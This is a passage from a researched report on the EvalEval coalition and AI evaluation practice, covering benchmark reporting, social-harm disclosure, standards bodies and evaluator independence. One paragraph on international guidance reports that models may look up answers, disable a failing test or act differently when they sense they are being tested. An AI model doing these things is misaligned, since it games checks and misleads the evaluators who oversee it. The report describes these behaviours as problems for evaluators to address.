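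Both positions are reasonable, because the standard setup tests every model under the same conditions, while the adapted one shows what the model can do with the memory features its developer offers. But the same conditions do not suit every model equally well. In agent results that Batzner and colleagues collected, changing the harness raised the accuracy of one version of Claude Opus and lowered that of another.

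ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores and explained the difference, which is the kind of reporting EvalEval wants. Temperature and maximum answer length would not have explained the difference. The June version of Evaluation Cards also asks for the harness in agent tests, and the EvalEval Coalition now asks developers on its site to disclose the harness version, how the model handles context and the number of attempts.

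Even complete instructions for running an evaluation may not reproduce its score. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks. On one benchmark, the same instructions selected different questions. On another, one model's official run contained only blank answers, which had scored zero.

### Reporting on social harms

The second gap concerns social impacts, which Solaiman and colleagues sorted into seven categories in 2023. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) used these categories in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* to compare what developers and outsiders publish. They gathered 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, such as papers and leaderboards. Of the later sources, 211 were entirely third-party. They also interviewed 10 people who work on models or evaluations.

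Annotators scored each report from 0 to 3 in each category. A 0 means the report contains no evaluation, a 1 means it mentions one vaguely, a 2 means it gives a concrete result, and a 3 means it describes the method in enough detail to understand it. For environmental and financial costs, a report also earns a 1 if it gives technical details from which a reader could estimate the cost, such as the type of chip.

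| Category | Example | Developer release reports with nothing | Third-party scores in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, stereotypes and representational harms | Harmful associations with a group | 67.2% | 465 |
| Sensitive content | Hate speech | 50.0% | 1,388 |
| Disparate performance | Worse results in some languages | 65.1% | 386 |
| Environmental costs and carbon emissions | Energy used in training | 58.6% | 154 |
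| Privacy and data protection | Leaks of personal data | 82.8% | 162 |
| Financial costs | Spending on computing | 53.8% | 164 |
| Data and content moderation labor | Annotators' pay and conditions | 91.9% | 0 |

The average score was 0.77 for developers and 2.64 for third parties. Labor appeared in only 15 of 186 developer release reports (8.06%), and no third-party source covered it. This is the study's firmest finding, and outsiders can't easily fill the gap because they usually cannot find out whom a company hired or what it paid them. Average scores for release reports vary widely by developer, with Google at 1.30, OpenAI at 0.74, Anthropic at 0.51 and xAI at zero. Two of EvalEval's hosts also scored low, EleutherAI at 0.61 and Hugging Face at 0.43.

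Comparing the developers' score of 0.77 with the third parties' 2.64 is unfair to developers. Reuel and colleagues found third-party papers by searching for each topic, with terms such as "carbon" and "stereotype". A paper about bias therefore gets a score for bias but doesn't get a zero for leaving out energy use, while a developer's release report gets a zero for every category it omits.

The study's own figures allow a fairer comparison. Developers' release reports average about 1.7 in the categories they cover. Outsiders still describe their tests more fully, but about half of the original gap arises because the study scores developers' reports as zero in categories they omit and doesn't do the same for outsiders. The study's regression analysis uses the same scores, so it doesn't solve this problem.

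The scale also measures disclosure, not quality. A developer that fully describes a bias test gets a 3 even if the test lacks construct validity. Reuel and colleagues also excluded joint evaluations with UK AISI and with METR and Apollo Research, two independent groups that test advanced models, because these evaluations covered subjects other than social impact, such as biosecurity. A developer could therefore test thoroughly for dangerous abilities and still score near zero. The study supports conclusions about social impact reporting, but not about safety testing in general.

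### The decline and the reasons for it

Reuel and colleagues report that developers' coverage has declined, especially on environmental costs and bias. Their quarterly averages, combined by year, give these scores:

| Year | Release reports | Environmental costs | Bias | All seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
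| 2025, first three quarters | 47 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.42 |

Environmental reporting fell sharply. Most of the drop had happened by early 2023, although the paper dates it to after the third quarter of that year. A second drop came in 2025. Reporting on bias also fell, but by a smaller amount and less steadily.

Scores partially rebounded in the third quarter of 2025. The overall average rose from 0.28 to 0.66, and the score for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09. The score for environmental costs fell further, from 0.27 to 0.18, and the score for labor stayed at zero. That quarter has only 11 reports, too few to establish a new trend.

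Part of the decline could come from a change in which organizations release models, but reporting also declined within some companies. Meta reported detailed bias results for OPT and the first two Llama generations, but mentioned bias only vaguely for its latest release in the study. Reuel and colleagues see similar trends at Google and Anthropic. Some information does appear later. Environmental figures for Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large came out roughly six to eighteen months after release, when many users had presumably already chosen a model.

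Interviewees gave several reasons for these gaps. One company employee said of bias that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said that firms leave out environmental figures to avoid looking bad. Interviewees also said that evaluations often run only if they help a product's adoption, affect business metrics or meet a legal requirement, and that staff and good tests are lacking. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers recruited people through their own contacts, and three of the ten worked in academia or civil society rather than for a company or nonprofit developer.

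### An objection to the categories

Berman, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation* that a general list of harms is the wrong starting point, and they cite the framework by Solaiman and colleagues as an example. According to MINT Lab's *Paper*, EvalEval accepted their paper as a poster for its own NeurIPS workshop.

Berman and colleagues argue that harm depends on where and how people use a system, so evaluators cannot reliably predict it from the model alone. A list of harms also encourages developers to trade one against another when the two may have no common measure. For example, if a model works badly in an Indigenous language, developers could collect more data in that language. But some Australian Aboriginal and Māori communities put control over their cultural knowledge, including language data, ahead of wider access to the technology. Berman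 and colleagues think such communities should lead these decisions.

They add that whoever writes the list has power over which harms count, and that standard methods make that choice harder to change. They would put governance first, with affected communities or governments overseeing how companies deploy AI and using lists of harms only as an aid.

The objection applies more strongly to the reporting study than to the 2023 framework. The framework has a second level for effects on people and society, such as inequality and loss of trust. Reuel and colleagues left that level out of their study because those effects depend on deployment. They accept that bias depends on context too, but consider tests of the model alone a useful early warning. That is a fair answer on bias, but it does not settle the language case, because a developer could earn a 3 for reporting a smaller performance gap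 after collecting the data against a community's wishes.

The objection is weaker for energy use, financial costs and labor. The electricity a company used for training and the wages it paid annotators do not depend on how people later use the model. Communities and governments would need such facts for the oversight Berman and colleagues propose, and often only the developer can supply them.

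## How does EvalEval relate to HELM, MLCommons, NIST and the safety institutes, and who disagrees?

EvalEval runs few tests of its own. It mostly studies and collects other people's results, so it depends on the organizations that build tests, run them and write guidance for them.

| Body | What it is | What it produces | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | A project of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) | Results for many models under common conditions | No new evaluations since 1 June |
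| MLCommons | An industry consortium | AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and Croissant, a format for describing datasets | An extension of Croissant covers evaluations |
| NIST and CAISI | The US standards agency and its AI testing center | Voluntary guidance | Drafts on benchmark testing (January) and custom evaluations (August) |
| UK AISI | A British government body | Tests of the most advanced models, and the testing software Inspect | Coordinates an international network of institutes |

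### HELM and MLCommons

Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* gives models the same questions in a common format and measures efficiency and bias as well as accuracy. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ran 24 models on five safety benchmarks covering six kinds of risk, including discrimination, harassment and fraud.

HELM's approach addresses much of EvalEval's complaint about reporting, since one team tests every model the same way, and part of its complaint about social harm. It doesn't settle whether the benchmarks are valid, because running a benchmark carefully doesn't show what it measures. HELM also can no longer replace saturated benchmarks, because it went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*. Volunteers keep the code and leaderboards available but will add no evaluations, and some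 tests may break as companies retire models or change their interfaces.

Projects like this are expensive. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that running HELM once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for commercial models, even though Anthropic and Microsoft let the HELM team use their models for free. The open models took another 20,000 hours on A100 chips.

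EvalEval's converter for HELM files now also keeps a closed leaderboard's results in a database that is still growing. The two projects also share people. Yifan Mai and Kevin Klyman both co-wrote *HELM Safety*, and Mai went on to co-write Every Eval Ever and Klyman to co-write Evaluation Cards. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that the coalition's reruns of HELM tests mostly matched the official results, apart from the faults described earlier.

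MLCommons is closest to EvalEval in its work on data standards. Batzner and colleagues modeled the design process for Every Eval Ever on the one used for Croissant, MLCommons' dataset metadata format. They collected structured feedback from about 40 researchers and looser comments from about 110. They generally included a field only if somebody already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and those contributors expected others to be able to supply it. Mubashara Akhtar, who led the saturation study, also co-wrote the Croissant paper.

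Croissant describes datasets, so a complete Croissant record may omit the temperature or prompt used to produce a score. A newer specification, Croissant tasks, describes a problem separately from the solution being evaluated. *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that the specification's developers applied it to five conference papers, and that it covers metrics but not yet research questions. Croissant tasks could therefore help with reproducibility, but not much with validity.

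AILuminate tests how chatbots respond to hazardous requests. As a shared industry test, it makes developers' safety scores easier to compare. But testing chatbots' answers can't measure energy use or annotators' pay, and somebody still has to check AILuminate's grades against harm in actual use.

### NIST and CAISI

In January 2026 CAISI released a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2). It covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft aims for validity, transparency and reproducibility. These aims roughly correspond to two of EvalEval's four complaints.

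NIST AI 800-3 sets out statistical models for interpreting benchmark scores and measuring their uncertainty, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*. Whether the top models on a benchmark can be told apart depends on this uncertainty, which EvalEval's saturation index handles in an unusual way.

NIST had largely accepted EvalEval's other complaints, but a gap remained on the fourth, social harm. Eighteen civil society groups, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance, raised it in a letter to NIST about the January draft. *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2026) praises the effort to improve validity and reproducibility. But according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the letter, the groups wanted NIST to make civil rights principles an explicit requirement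 and to encourage benchmarks for particular fields, such as housing and lending.

NIST's August draft describes a four-stage method for organizations to design their own assessments of AI systems, in place of one-size-fits-all tests (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). Comments closed on 6 October (NIST, 2026). A lender could use such a method to test for discrimination in its own loan decisions. But results from custom tests are harder to compare, and comparison is the main purpose of EvalEval's database.

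There is little documentation of EvalEval's connection to CAISI. In Evaluation Cards, Reuel and colleagues mention "ongoing engagement" with CAISI, UK AISI and other institutes but don't describe it.

### UK AISI and the international network

The connection to UK AISI is firmer. The institute co-hosted the December 2025 workshop in San Diego, according to EvalEval's event page. EvalEval's converter reads logs from Inspect, the institute's evaluation framework. Lennart Luettgau and Cozmin Ududec co-wrote both the Oxford review of 445 benchmarks and a joint UK AISI and CAISI paper on analyzing test logs.

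Inspect helps most with reporting, because it records how a test ran. Reuel and colleagues compare 16 reporting tools and judge that Inspect has a full format for run data and HELM has a partial one. Only Evaluation Cards covers all six functions they compare, though they chose those functions themselves.

UK AISI also coordinates a network of such institutes, which dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members completed their first guidance for third-party evaluators in July 2026.

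That guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, agrees with EvalEval on three of its four complaints:

- **Validity.** Evaluators should define what they are measuring, test its parts separately and explain why the tasks represent it. These steps closely follow the Oxford checklist.
- **Saturation.** They should check whether a benchmark still separates high-scoring models, especially when testing the most advanced ones.
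- **Reporting.** They should keep full logs and record the model version, provider, code version, prompts and settings. They should also report uncertainty.

The bibliography lists the Oxford review, *Measurement to Meaning* and the Microsoft-led position paper, but none of the coalition's own studies. So papers on validity that EvalEval hosted or its members helped write have reached governments, but the coalition's index, database and cards have had no visible influence on this guidance.

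The guidance is more precise about comparability than EvalEval's signals are. It calls for the same scoring rules for every model but allows prompts and settings to vary when the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. On that view, ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra measure different things. A comparability flag in Evaluation Cards is then a reason to check the settings, not necessarily a sign of a mistake.

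The guidance also covers problems that no reporting form would catch. Models may find the answers online or disable a failing test, and they may behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. The guidance recommends that evaluators read transcripts, refine prompts on one set of questions, and take the final score from another. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score.

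The document does not cover social harms. It largely covers capability tests and excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which would rule out most tests of stereotyping. An example about hiring software concerns whether an employer would rather miss strong candidates or let weak ones through, and does not mention discrimination. The network's members had come a little closer to the subject in earlier discussions. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists testing across languages and cultures among their points of agreement, because safeguards may work differently from place to place. The July guidance does not recommend this.

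### Disagreements over priorities and paperwork

EvalEval seems to have drawn few direct rebuttals. The clearest is by Berman and colleagues, who named the 2023 framework in arguing against general lists of harms. Other outsiders who name the coalition tend to describe or use its work. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* presents Every Eval Ever as a response to costly and fragmented data. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites the social impact study as evidence that evaluation underrepresents people from the Global South. The remaining critics disagree with arguments that EvalEval makes but do not respond to EvalEval directly.

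One disagreement is whether severe risks should come before everyday harms. The institutes concentrate on advanced capabilities, and EvalEval's social impact study left out joint reports with UK AISI on subjects such as biosecurity. Those who put severe risks first usually argue that a catastrophe can't be undone and that few people have the access or expertise to test for one. The civil society groups argue that people already face unfair treatment in housing and lending, and that AI may add to it. Weidinger and colleagues suggest starting with high-risk uses, such as medicine, law, education and finance, or with the most vulnerable groups. That would include harms that are both everyday and severe, such as a wrong diagnosis.

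The two priorities compete for skilled testers, but much less when the task is disclosure. A company that knows how much electricity it used or what it paid its annotators can publish the figures without taking anyone off biosecurity testing. EvalEval's argument is therefore strongest on labor and energy. Bias and privacy involve a real trade-off because they need new tests and people to run them.

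Documentation takes time too, and EvalEval's members concede much of this objection. In Evaluation Cards, Reuel and colleagues write that forms evaluators fill in by hand duplicate work and have rarely caught on, so the team extracts what it can automatically. Reuel and colleagues also warn, in the social impact study, that new reporting requirements could fall hardest on small developers and on organizations in the Global South.

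On the other side, Weidinger and colleagues say that tests for performance differences between demographic groups became more common after the model card template asked for them. Shared records can also save money. According to IBM Research, the Every Eval Ever team estimates that repeating the runs in its database would cost up to $370,000, excluding agents and reasoning models. A small developer that reuses those results may gain more than it spends on filling in the form, though nobody has measured this.

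The institutes have not settled how much to ask evaluators to report. When the network's members met people from the AI industry in San Diego in 2025, they could not agree on how flexible a report template should be. France's institute has since advised evaluators with few resources to ask first which decision a test will inform, and what result would change it. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute favors openness but would withhold test data on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, as well as details of methods for defeating a model's safeguards. EvalEval's site would mark both these omissions and careless ones as missing. A field for information withheld for a stated reason would help readers tell them apart.

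Another dispute is about pace, because standards need consultation and tests can become outdated while it goes on. The network's July guidance still cited NIST's January draft, and a benchmark as hard as FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted little more than a year. This is a good argument against writing particular benchmarks into rules. It is a weaker argument against standards for method, because the advice to define the skill and report the uncertainty also applies to next year's test. EvalEval's data format falls between the two, and its maintainers issue new versions to cover developments such as agents.

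### The case for testing in real use

Weidinger and colleagues challenge the whole practice of judging AI products by fixed tests. Their argument implies that better benchmarks with better records would still leave out much of what matters. They are not opponents of EvalEval, though. The group includes Hanna Wallach and Olawale Salaudeen, who led two of the validity papers, and Sanmi Koyejo, who co-wrote several of the coalition's studies.

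Weidinger and colleagues draw on the history of other industries. Drugs and vaccines go through clinical trials before they are sold, but some side effects appear only once many people use them. Reports to a US database of adverse events helped researchers discover heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and officials then issued a warning and changed the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. Car regulators first concentrated on drivers' mistakes, then on how well a car protects its occupants, and later on pedestrians and cyclists. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that AI testing needs measures tied to real use, repeated refinement of those measures, and well-funded institutions to do the work.

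With misinformation, for example, a benchmark can check whether a model's statements are true. Finding out whether people believe the false ones requires a study with human participants, and measuring how far they spread requires a study of the platforms that carry them. But by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with a system, and fewer than 10% considered the wider context.

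Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) go further in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*. They use 28 cases from education, healthcare, software engineering and law to argue that evaluators should measure *utility*, which they define as the change in a person's capability after sustained use of a system. By this measure, a tutoring program would succeed if its students learned more, regardless of how its underlying model scored on a mathematics test. The cases illustrate the gap between scores and usefulness but can't show how common it is.

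Real-use studies also have weaknesses. By the time a year-long study of students ends, the company may have replaced the model. Companies hold most of the usage data, so outsiders would again depend on what they disclose. Tests that begin after release also come too late for some harms, which is why Weidinger and colleagues want testing both before and after release, with each used to correct the other. For example, if monitoring found that programmers often misunderstood AI-written code that worked, developers could add a readability test to their benchmarks.

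EvalEval is only partly equipped for the kind of evaluation Weidinger and colleagues have in mind. Its large studies leave out effects on people and society, and its database covers human preference judgments and multi-agent tests only in part. NIST's custom assessments and the Singapore institute's advice on testing whole systems come closer.

### Who counts as independent?

EvalEval wants more third-party evaluation, which is worth more if the third parties are independent. In September 2026 over 100 people, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, signed an open letter on *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside AI companies. Several company leaders had just called for such arrangements. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

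1. No AI company may own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it or make payment depend on its findings.
2. Each company should admit several evaluators with different expertise and let them disagree in public.
3. Evaluators should be free to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, with only limited and temporary redactions.
4. Companies may not retaliate against them, and their funding should survive an unflattering report.
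5. They should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff.

Stella Biderman signed in a personal capacity. The third condition is close to EvalEval's demand for published methods, but the fifth requires something no public database can supply.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that the Forum's members would pass. Bak-Coleman writes that many of the twelve member organizations grew on money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much work on AI risk. Some of the billionaires behind the charities also invest in AI companies, and staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if investors in oil companies funded the groups that inspected those companies.

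The letter's first condition does leave this gap, because it rules out ownership by an AI company but not grants from a charity whose donors hold shares in one. However, the signatories do want evaluators to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman documents connections but gives no case in which a funder changed a finding, so the charge is limited to one about public trust, which is mostly how Bak-Coleman frames it. The post doesn't say who should pay instead.

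Adan and colleagues treat the same money differently. They studied 12 African evaluation projects and the network's three published joint tests, and asked who controlled the computers, data, funding and access to models. They count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control because the funder can't withdraw it at will during the funded period. Free computing credits from a provider count as only partly under the evaluator's control. In one joint test, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and translated data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the UK led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running any models. They conclude that an evaluator who designs a test but doesn't control the means to run it is partly independent at best. A philanthropic grant could let an evaluator stop relying on a company's computers and still leave it open to Bak-Coleman's objection.

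EvalEval also has conflicts of interest. Reuel and colleagues disclose in the social impact study that some coalition members had worked on models or evaluations it covers, and the saturation study has a similar disclosure. Evaluation Cards lists OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among Koyejo's funders, alongside public agencies and foundations. Every Eval Ever has co-authors who work at IBM and Meta.

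The researchers applied one procedure to every report, had a second person independently score 390 items, and released the data so that others can check the scores. Two of the coalition's hosts, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, received low marks, which show no sign of favoritism. Still, the coalition's members chose the categories and wrote the scoring guide. A rescoring by people with no stake in the rated models would be a better test than any disclosure.
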